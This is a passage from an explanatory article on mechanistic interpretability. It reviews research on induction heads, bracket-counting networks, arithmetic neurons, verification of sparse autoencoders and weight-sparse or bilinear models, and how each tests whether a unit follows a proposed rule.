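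There is evidence that real heads compare more than one token. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports replacing an induction head's attention with an idealised version that attends only to the first token of the text and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the head. Including two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained even in a two-layer model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Akyürek and colleagues, who, in models trained on artificial languages, found heads that match more than one token.

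A forum post, *Some common confusion about induction heads*, argues that a head's behaviour on random tokens is weak evidence of what it does on natural text. The head might normally do something more complicated and fall back on induction when random tokens provide no other pattern to use. For example, some heads that pass the random-token test can also track the matching word when a sentence appears in several languages.

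A test on random tokens can also miss similar heads that copy whole words by meaning, because random tokens rarely form meaningful words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe such heads, which work independently of the heads that copy single tokens. When the researchers ablated the token-copying heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

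Passing the test therefore shows that a head can apply the rule to almost any tokens, but not that this is what it mostly does. Heads with high scores do matter on real tasks, however. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores damaged models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

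### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

Researchers usually simplify a head before studying it in detail, for example by plotting its activations in two or three dimensions. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such simplifications still match the original network on new kinds of input.

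In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next symbol in 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening partners. The models were nearly perfect on new bracket structures and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

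The networks had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer seemed to compute the depth at each position, meaning the number of brackets still open, and the second seemed to use the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways and compared each simplified model with the original.

| Simplification | Where it matches the original | Where it departs from the original |
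|---|---|---|
| Keep only the few dimensions in which activations vary most | Familiar structures | New structures and deeper nesting, where it does worse |
| Replace each activation vector with the centre of its cluster | Familiar structures | New structures and deeper nesting, where it does worse |
| Give all attention to the highest-scoring token | Familiar and new structures | Deeper nesting, where it does slightly better |

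A simplified model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar structures. But its predictions differed considerably from the original's on new structures, which the original handled almost perfectly. Judging the network by the simplified model would therefore underestimate how well it handles new structures.

Friedman and colleagues calculated the dimensions and clusters from 1,000 training strings, so both preserve what varies most in those strings. One prominent feature is whether the depth is odd or even. Knowing this rules out many wrong brackets, because there is always an even number of symbols between a bracket and its partner. But it doesn't distinguish a depth of four from a depth of six, and the simplified models often attended to a bracket an even number of positions from the right one. The original network also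 stores finer information about depth, but this contributes less to the variation, and the simplification loses part of it. The network may use further dimensions for depths above ten, which a calculation on shallower strings would miss.

The third simplification, which doesn't use any data, errs in the opposite direction and makes the network look slightly more reliable than it is. On deep strings, the original network sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but also attends to others, which can spoil the prediction. The simplified version ignores the others and gets the answer right.

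Part of the gap may have little to do with unusual inputs. The familiar structures had a maximum length of 30, much shorter than the training strings, because long structures almost never repeat. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new structures, and the results were almost the same as on the long new structures, so a simplification that fails on those strings is failing on ordinary data. The simplified models also did worse on new structures of at most 32 symbols, which makes length a less likely explanation, though those strings may have been longer on average. The tests with deeper nesting did use unusual inputs, because the training data contained nothing deeper than ten.

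The researchers also trained models to predict the next character in Java code, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the original better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Reducing one head, apparently an induction head, from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered the model's agreement with the original to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages, counting only cases that the original got right.

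Some new kinds of input caused no gap. One was Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other parts of the code also help to predict brackets. Another was new instructions containing "jump", a verb the model had seen only on its own. Earlier work had found that models that can follow such instructions represent "jump" much like other verbs. If that holds here, a simplification fitted to the training data already covers it. This suggests that simplifications are safest when new inputs produce activations similar to familiar ones. Researchers can check for this similarity before relying on a simplification.

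### The same accuracy with different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Wattenberg and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every bracket must also close properly. Every training string satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `(()`. The networks all appeared to learn roughly the same algorithm.

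All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. To find out which rule each had learned, Li and colleagues tested them on 1,000 strings like `())(`, which has two brackets of each type but closes one pair before opening it. Such strings are true under the counting rule but false under the nesting rule.

Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule on every test string, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. Many three-layer networks fell in between. Twelve single-layer networks instead answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using this shortcut on ordinary strings, because it would get half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early in training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs.

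They then asked whether they could predict a network's rule by looking inside it while it processed ordinary strings. If a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but breaks the nesting rule, its depth must become negative somewhere, as it does at the third symbol of `())(`. So they looked for attention heads that separate positions with negative depth from all others, giving every position in one group more attention than any position in the other. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of strings that contained both kinds of position.

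Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. Training settings that produced both the heads and the rule don't fully explain this, because within every setting that led to a real mixture of outcomes, the median network without such a head followed the rule no more often than the bottom quarter of those with one.

### Signs that predict a rule without implementing it

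To test whether the networks relied on these heads, Li and colleagues next made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Some heads always favour positions with negative depth, and networks that had them on the test strings followed the nesting rule less often after this ablation. Other heads, called sign-matching heads, favour negative depth only if the string also ends at a negative depth. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* often after the ablation. The presence of sign-matching heads was just as good a sign that a network followed the nesting rule as the presence of the first type, but sign-matching heads seem to have interfered with the rule.

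This ablation changes every head at once, so other heads could be responsible. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern, with smaller effects, when they ablated one head at a time. A more important qualification is that they sorted the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on ordinary strings instead, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings became negative-depth detectors on the test strings.

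An internal feature can predict what a network will do without being part of how the network does it. For example, a network that learns to track depth might develop several heads that reflect depth, only some of which contribute to its answer. Similarly, if a unit's activity is closely related to a rule, that could be good evidence that the network computes the rule somewhere but poor evidence that this unit does. The relationship may be enough for forecasting the network's behaviour, but editing the unit to change that behaviour could have the opposite of the intended effect.

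This kind of forecasting is also hard to do for large language models. Li and colleagues could establish the correlation because they had 270 networks trained on the same task, and comparable populations of large language models rarely exist. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

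The ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5 percentage points on average. Its effects on ordinary and test strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues think that other parts of the network can compensate on ordinary inputs but become unreliable on unusual ones. If so, a unit that seems unnecessary on ordinary inputs may still matter a great deal on unusual ones.

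### When failure counts against a rule

One objection to all these tests is that any unit may misbehave on strange enough inputs, so failure there might not mean that it computes something other than the rule on the inputs it was trained for. A researcher who saw only the test strings, for example, would conclude that the twelve networks that used the first bracket classify strings by their first symbol, which is false for ordinary strings.

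Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) answer this objection well in *Position*. They argue that an interpretation should predict behaviour under controlled changes that preserve the proposed mechanism and break its rivals. They cite work by McCoy and colleagues on models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. These models did well on standard test sets but failed on sentences designed to expose shortcuts based on grammar, such as treating any conclusion made up of words from the first sentence as following from it. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same ordinary words, so if a model classifies one as following from the other, unfamiliar words can't explain the error.

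To judge whether a mechanism still works on new inputs, a researcher needs to know what signals it receives. Suppose the second layer of a bracket network compares depths correctly, but the first layer gives it nearly identical signals for depths of 14 and 16. The network will fail on deep strings even though the second layer still computes its rule. Friedman and colleagues found that activations for depths beyond the training range were less distinct from one another, so failures there are weak evidence against the matching rule. Recording the signals that reach a unit can show whether the new input has disrupted them.

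Small details of a test can also disrupt a mechanism. In one measurement, Olsson and colleagues accidentally left out the token that normally marks the start of a text, and some heads that matched prefixes on real data got unusually low scores. This problem would be hard to spot from the scores alone, so it helps to include control inputs that are equally unusual but for which the rule and its rivals predict the same output. If the unit fails as often on the controls, it is probably failing because the inputs are unusual.

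It also helps to check whether the errors match a particular rival rule, and whether that rule fits the training data. The counting rule explains how 66 networks behave on both ordinary and test strings, so there is a strong case that those networks didn't learn nesting. The first-bracket rule explains how the twelve networks classify test strings, but not how they classify ordinary ones. Li and colleagues' test strings are a good model because they contain the same two symbols as the training strings and have lengths chosen in the same way.

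Before they see the results, researchers should decide which changes preserve the mechanism. Otherwise they can dismiss any failure as a sign that the input was too strange.

### Why a unit can pass and still have exceptions

Even a well-designed test of this kind will usually miss memorised exceptions, as the new windows did in the toy example, because the exceptions are in the training data. Random tokens are especially unlikely to include them. Suppose an induction head has learned not to copy in one three-token phrase that appears once in every million windows of ordinary text. A few million ordinary windows would probably include the phrase, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random window matches it only about once in 125 trillion draws. The head could therefore pass a very large test on random tokens and still break the rule whenever the phrase appears in real text.

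## Searching for inputs where the rule and the unit disagree

Random windows can miss exceptions to the rule, so a researcher has to search for them deliberately. If there are few enough windows, the simplest search is to try them all.

### Trying every window

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 one-token windows, 2.5 billion two-token windows and 125 trillion three-token windows. At 10,000 windows per second, checking every window takes five seconds for one-token windows, about three days for two-token windows and nearly 400 years for three-token windows.

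A complete search finds every window where the rule and the unit disagree, but it can't show whether the unit computes the rule or uses a complete lookup table. Its result also holds only for the context in which the windows appeared.

Simple arithmetic has few enough inputs to check every one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta that reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token. If both numbers are between 0 and 300, there are 90,601 possible additions. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation on a grid, with one number on each axis. A neuron that depends only on the first number produces bands parallel to an axis, one that depends on the sum produces diagonal stripes, and one that has stored the answer to a single addition produces a dot.

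Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on the 200 neurons in each of 16 layers that most affected the model's answers, or 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the model's score for numbers in that range. Others fire when a number is two more than a multiple of five, when the tens digit of the result is 6, or when the two numbers are equal. None of these neurons computes the answer alone. On "226 − 68 =", several each raise the score for 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

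The study matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic, but the test was lenient. For a heuristic that covered k prompts, the researchers took the k prompts with the strongest response from the neuron and required the two lists to overlap by at least 60%. (For neurons that promote an answer directly, the response measure also included how much the neuron favoured the right answer.) A neuron could therefore pass even if 40% of the heuristic's prompts were missing from its own list. Most of these labels mean that the neuron responds mainly when the rule applies, which is a weaker claim than saying it computes the rule.

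The gaps may explain some of the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. So the neurons seem to respond too weakly or promote the right number too little on those prompts, though both the difference and the sample were small.

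### A table entry that covers 200 sums

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes similar plots for Claude 3.5 Haiku, covering all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The units are features of a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that uses rarely active features to reproduce the output of a model's neurons. On 36 + 59, one group of features computes an approximate sum, near 92, and another computes the last digit, 5, which together give 95.

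The second group includes a feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues call it a lookup-table feature, a fair name because the model has memorised which last digit goes with that pair. But the entry applies to 200 of the 10,000 additions, which form a regular lattice on the plot instead of a single dot. Fifty-five such entries, one for each unordered pair of digits, would give the last digit of any sum, including sums that never appeared in training. Such a table resembles the toy comparator made of ten small detectors, whose entries also contain only the variables that the rule uses.

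The grid is complete for only one way of writing an addition. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. That year is 1959 + 36, so the last digits are again 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A researcher who had only the grid would not know that the feature also helps the model date journal articles.

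Other models reuse addition too. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

Even a complete grid can fit more than one description. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating them, like moving the hand of a clock. The paper describes individual neurons in one of these models, GPT-J, as helping to build the helix for a + b or to read the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J.

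Suppose a neuron fires whenever cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) is above 0.9. When a and b are whole numbers, the cosine is 1 if their sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so this neuron has the same plot as one that follows the heuristic "the sum ends in 5". The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a neuron could take its input from a helix and still respond to a simple numerical pattern. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but think these are only part of the mechanism.

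### Maximising the disagreement

When there are too many windows to try, a search can start from one window and keep changing it in whatever way increases the disagreement. Let u(w) be the unit's activation, scaled so that 0 is silent and 1 is a typical firing, and let r(w) be 1 if the rule is true and 0 if it is false. The search has two versions:

- For false positives, where the rule predicts a firing that doesn't happen, maximise 1 − u(w) − λc(w) over windows with r(w) = 1.
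- For false negatives, where the unit fires although the rule is false, maximise u(w) − λc(w) over windows with r(w) = 0.

Here c(w) measures how unnatural the window is, and λ sets how much that matters.

Each version keeps the rule's output fixed. Without this restriction, a search for ways to turn off the comparator in the toy example could change *dad* to *bad*. The comparator would turn off correctly, because the first and last letters no longer match. Running the versions separately also ensures a search for both kinds of error, even if one is easier to find.

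In the toy example, a search for false positives can start from *dad* and change either the middle letter or both ends to another matching pair, which gives 18 possible moves. A search for false negatives can start from *hid* and change any one letter, as long as the ends stay different, which gives 25 moves. The toy units either fire or don't, so the search tries every move.

| Unit | Disagreements one move from *dad* (rule true) | Disagreements one move from *hid* (rule false) |
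|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 0 | 0 |
| Table of 20 positives | 8, such as *did* | 0 |
| Comparator with two exceptions | 1, *gag* | 0 |
| Middle-letter detector | 8, such as *did* | 2, *had* and *hbd* |

If c(w) is 0 for English words and 1 for other strings, and λ is 0.1, then *had* scores 1 and *hbd* scores 0.9, so the search returns the real word.

The search found *gag* only because it started nearby. From *did*, it would need two moves, and the unit fires normally on every window in between, so nothing would guide the search towards the exception. The search from *hid* misses *bed* for the same reason. Guided search works best when the activation changes gradually as the search approaches a disagreement. For memorised exceptions, starting from the training windows works better.

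### Searching through text

Text has no half-way points between one token and another, so a search can't adjust it smoothly. It can, however, use a gradient to estimate how much the activation would change if a different token were in a given position, then test the most promising replacements. (If the unit replaces negative totals with zero, the gradient vanishes while the unit is silent, so a search for false negatives should use the total before this step.)

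Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, used such a search to find text that strongly activates neurons in Pythia-12B. They started from 12 random tokens and kept eight prompts at a time, each with a different penalty for unnatural text. At each of 300 steps, they shortlisted 512 tokens for each position, tried 32 single-token changes to each prompt, and kept the best prompt for each penalty.

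This search maximises activation without using a rule, but adding one is easy. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the model predict "dog" next, and rejected any that contained "dog". Without that restriction, the search often just repeated the word.

One neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search found that it also responds strongly to the misspellings "exmaple" and "Exsample", which a researcher might have to read a lot of text to find. It responds more strongly to odd combinations such as "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. This suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, because a second phrase would not increase its response if it only checked whether any of them was present.

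A search that finds no disagreement is much weaker evidence than one that finds a disagreement. Thompson and colleagues ran their search on this neuron 60 times from different random starts, and the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, so someone who ran the search once could have missed the neuron's main function.

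### Proving a bound over a whole set

*Formal verification* avoids this problem by calculating limits on a unit's output that hold for every input in a set, without testing inputs individually. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x − 3y − 1), where x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and y is between −0.1 and 0.1. Its lowest possible output is 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 − 1 = 0.5, and its highest is 1.5. If the rule is true throughout this set, these limits prove that the unit never wrongly outputs zero there.

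In larger networks, the calculated limits are often wider than the true ones, so a proof can fail even when no counterexample exists. For example, if two neurons both copy x, and x has a range 0.2 wide, their difference is always 0, but a method that tracks only each neuron's range would put it between −0.2 and 0.2. Better methods also track some of the dependencies between neurons.

A researcher could verify a local rule by writing it as a small network, subtracting its output from the unit's, and bounding the difference. Ladner and Althoff (2026) do something similar in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They bound how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the model's activations, and how far a transcoder's output can be from the output of the neurons it replaces.

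They first measured how much the features change when a sentence is reworded. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced all the content words before a chosen word, or had a language model paraphrase the sentence while keeping the chosen word. They then calculated the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The results below are for the layer with the least overlap.

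| Model and type of auxiliary network | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
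| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means the two lists share eight or nine of their 20 features, and 0.05 means they share about two. The GPT-2 autoencoder is by far the worst case, and its average overlap across layers was 0.37 after one word was replaced with a synonym. The overlap can fall at least as low as these figures, and a better search might find rewordings that lower it further.

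Ladner and Althoff looked for the smallest distance δ for which a verifier could prove that every coordinate of the reconstruction was within δ of the original, raising or lowering δ after each attempt. They also searched for inputs with a large difference, which gives a lower limit on the true worst case. In layer 1 of GPT-2, they could typically guarantee a δ below 1 for the autoencoder, but rewording the text can shift the model's own activations by about that much. Both the guaranteed δ and the lower limit rose in later layers, so loose calculations can't be the only reason the guaranteed δ rose.

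The same calculations can prove that a feature will stay among the strongest. Suppose the list holds the two strongest features, and A's strength must lie between 5 and 7, B's between 3 and 6, and C's between 2 and 4. Only B could exceed A, so A is certain to stay on the list. Both A and C could exceed B, so B might drop off.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the range of possible differences. This reduced the guaranteed δ by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to only 13.9. But they could still guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features. Evidently, the autoencoder can reconstruct the model's activations closely even if the top features don't remain the top ones.

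The guarantees also may not cover every paraphrase. The verifier can't yet follow a set of sentences through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff handled each layer separately, using a region around recorded activations. That region can include activations that no sentence produces, and it might miss a paraphrase they didn't try. Linking the layer 6 result to the neighbouring layers would require a region about five times as large.

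### When the model changes too

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that 21% of the single-synonym edits changed the model's next-token prediction. In those cases, different features may accurately reflect a different computation. They attribute the small number of guaranteed features after retraining to this fragility in the model.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) also found evidence against the autoencoders themselves. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, they searched for similar inputs that activate different features and for unrelated inputs that activate the same ones. They found that small edits could change the features while barely changing the model's activations.

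Neither result tests whether any particular feature follows its description. If a feature responds to "car" earlier in the sentence, it should stop activating when "automobile" replaces that word. This lowers the overlap even though the feature is following its rule. The change counts as a disagreement only if the rule makes the same prediction for both sentences.

### Deciding what a counterexample means

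One clear disagreement refutes the claim that a rule describes exactly what a unit computes, but nearly every description of a trained unit would fail this standard. Superposition makes units respond slightly to unrelated features, and a search that tries hundreds of changes at every step can combine these slight responses until the unit fires. A counterexample found this way shows little about how the unit normally operates.

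As with out-of-distribution tests, researchers should settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether "exmaple" counts as an instance of "example". They should also compare any unexpected activation with the unit's usual activations, since one at 5% of the usual strength is a much less serious disagreement than one at full strength.

The most informative step is probably to test windows close to the counterexample, changing details that the rule ignores. If the disagreement persists and the researcher can describe the pattern well enough to predict new cases, the rule is wrong or incomplete. It also helps to run the same search on a control unit built to compute the rule from equally noisy signals.

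| What the researcher finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Similar windows also cause strong disagreements, in a predictable pattern | The rule is wrong or too narrow |
| Only this window causes a disagreement, and it occurs in the training data | A memorised exception |
| Only this window causes a disagreement, and it is unlike anything in the training data | Ordinary fragility |
| The search makes the control unit fail just as easily | Ordinary fragility, often because the signals reaching the unit have changed |

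By these criteria, the misspellings found by Thompson and colleagues refute the rule "fires on correctly spelled phrases that introduce an example". The neuron responds strongly to several misspellings, and anyone who has seen a few could predict others. The natural correction is to include misspellings, but the corrected rule must also be tested by a search. It would still fail as a full description of this neuron, because many prompts unrelated to examples produce activations of up to 5.

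## Reading the computation from the weights

A search for disagreements has to run the unit on one window after another. But the unit's weights determine its output on every window, so a researcher who can read them may be able to work out what the unit computes without running it. For the four letter-matching units, this takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### The toy units written out

Suppose each unit is the output of a network with one hidden layer and 30 inputs, one for each letter in each position. F(d) is 1 if the first letter is d and 0 otherwise, and M and L work the same way for the middle and last letters. On *dad*, F(d), M(a) and L(d) are 1 and the other 27 inputs are 0. Each hidden neuron outputs its total, or zero if the total is negative, and the unit's output is the sum of these values.

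The comparator has ten hidden neurons, one for each letter. The neuron for d computes

max(0, F(d) + L(d) − 1),

which is 1 if d is at both ends and 0 otherwise.

The table has twenty hidden neurons, one for each stored window. The neuron for *dad* computes

max(0, F(d) + M(a) + L(d) − 2),

which is 1 only on *dad*.

The comparator with exceptions adds two neurons to the comparator's ten. One is max(0, F(g) + M(a) + L(g) − 2), which the output subtracts to cancel the response to *gag*. The other is max(0, F(b) + M(e) + L(d) − 2), which adds a response to *bed*. The middle-letter detector needs only one neuron, max(0, M(a) + M(b)).

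| Unit | Hidden neurons | Nonzero weights on the end letters | Nonzero weights on the middle letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Table of 20 positives | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Comparator with two exceptions | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Middle-letter detector | 1 | 0 | 2 |

We can tell the four units apart from their weights, without testing them. The comparator has no weight on the middle letter, so changing that letter can't affect its output, whatever the end letters are. The weights also show the exceptions, *gag* and *bed*, because each has its own neuron that responds to a particular middle letter. Running 260 new windows couldn't reveal them.

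The number of hidden neurons is a less reliable sign, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. A comparator needs only two hidden neurons if its weights assign the letters the numbers 0 to 9. One neuron computes how far the first letter is above the last, and the other computes how far the last is above the first. The output is 1 minus their sum, or zero if that is negative. An exception doesn't need its own neuron either, since adding a weight of −1 from M(a) to the original comparator's g neuron keeps that neuron at zero on *gag* and changes nothing else.

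The table's behaviour can also come from a rule. Ten neurons of the form max(0, F(d) + L(d) + M(a) + M(b) − 2) together compute "the ends match and the middle letter is a or b". Their combined output matches the table's on all 1,000 windows, so no test on windows could distinguish the two. The weights show the difference, since each neuron accepts either a or b as the middle letter.

Ordinary training rarely produces weights this tidy. Nearly every weight in a typical network is nonzero. Du and colleagues also found that exceptions were stored as small changes to neurons that also followed the rule.

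### Transformers with most weights at zero

Researchers can train networks to have tidier weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

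Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activation. They acknowledge that this is an imperfect check of whether the model uses the circuit. A circuit consists of *nodes* (neurons and other single quantities) and *edges* (the nonzero weights between them). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a *dense* model, one with ordinary weights, that predicted code equally well.

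In one task, the model has to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it starts from two tokens, `("` and `('`. One neuron in the first layer is positive on both tokens, so it detects that a quotation has started. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type of quotation mark.

An attention head then carries the type to the end of the string. A head compares a *query* at the current position with a *key* at each earlier position, attends most where the two match best, and copies a *value* from there. In this circuit, the query is always positive, the key comes from the neuron that detects a quotation, and the value comes from the neuron that records its type. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

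None of the circuit's nine edges carries information about the text inside the quotation marks, so the circuit can't be storing separate answers for particular strings. But the two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and an exception could enter through the 32 that aren't in the circuit. Someone could still check those 32 one by one, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a researcher could understand this circuit without any examples of the task.

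They also checked whether the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data. Some do, but others also respond to things outside the task. So "detects an opening quotation mark" may correctly describe what a node does on this task without covering everything it responds to.

**Counting brackets.** In another task, the model has to close a list of numbers with one square bracket if the list is flat and two if it is a list within a list. The obvious rule is to count how many brackets are still open. The circuit does something else, in three steps:

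1. The token for an opening bracket switches on a signal at its own position.
2. An attention head attends equally to every position so far, so its output is the average of this signal over the whole context.
3. A second head compares the average with a fixed cut-off and promotes the double bracket only if the average is higher.

On lists of similar length, the average rises with the number of open brackets, so the circuit gives the right answer. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the cut-off is 0.075. A flat list of 20 tokens with one opening bracket averages 0.05, which is below the cut-off, and a nested list of the same length with two averages 0.10, which is above it.

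Given these weights, the model should fail in two cases. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no new brackets, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should close it as if it were flat. If the flat list follows a comment containing a stray opening bracket, and the whole text is still 20 tokens long, the average rises to 0.10 and the model should close the list as if it were nested.

Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. With nothing frozen, the model predicted a single bracket for very long nested lists, and the errors followed the size of the averaged signal. Someone who tested only lists of ordinary length, without stray brackets, could have concluded that the model counts.

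The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that they rely on an average too, but the evidence for them is weaker because other mechanisms could also get worse as the text gets longer.

### How far the sparse circuits reach

The bracket counter is much harder to read from the weights alone than the string circuit. Gao and colleagues counted the edges that connect the parts of three circuits to the rest of the network.

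| Circuit | Parts described | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |

The bracket counter's total leaves out 59 other channels and neurons, which add 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task. They found it by first narrowing the network to the parts that matter for lists. Even then, each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day of work.

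Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active. One node in the bracket circuit has three distinct activation levels, one each for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. A rule that predicts only whether such a node is on or off would miss part of what it does.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The researchers have therefore started to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between its activations and those of a dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, translated this change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the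 string with a single mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect in a second task. These results are early and come from a four-layer model.

### Layers that multiply

In an ordinary dense layer, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The effect of one input then depends on all the others, and it is hard to tell from the weights what several neurons compute together. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid this by using a *bilinear* layer, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Each output of the layer is then a sum of products of two inputs, with one weight for each pair.

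The toy comparator's output in this form is F(a)L(a) + F(b)L(b) + … + F(j)L(j), so only ten pairs have nonzero weight, and none involves the middle letter.

Real layers have far more pairs, so Pearce and colleagues rewrite the sum exactly as

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

where x is the list of inputs, each v is a pattern of inputs, and λ is the strength of that pattern. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the table of pair weights. If only a few of the λs are large, a researcher can concentrate on a few patterns. This was the case in a network that recognised handwritten digits. The strongest patterns for the digit 5, for example, detect its top and bottom strokes. Keeping only a handful of patterns for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

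The method also worked on a task with a known answer. The network had to label an image "true" if it closely resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. One strong pattern in the weights computed this similarity. Two weaker patterns seemed to fit quirks of the training images, and they disappeared when the researchers regularised training more strongly. Reading the weights separated the rule from these two patterns, which an accuracy test could not have done. Other researchers had already worked out the rule in an earlier network trained on this task, but they needed the training data and a hint. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Pearce and colleagues had to train a new network with a bilinear layer.

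Pearce and colleagues found a clearer case of overfitting in digit networks that they trained without regularisation. Some of the patterns in the weights were concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of the images, so ordinary test images would rarely expose the overfitting. They used the patterns to build a faint mask that covers only those pixels, and adding it to images made the network misclassify them.

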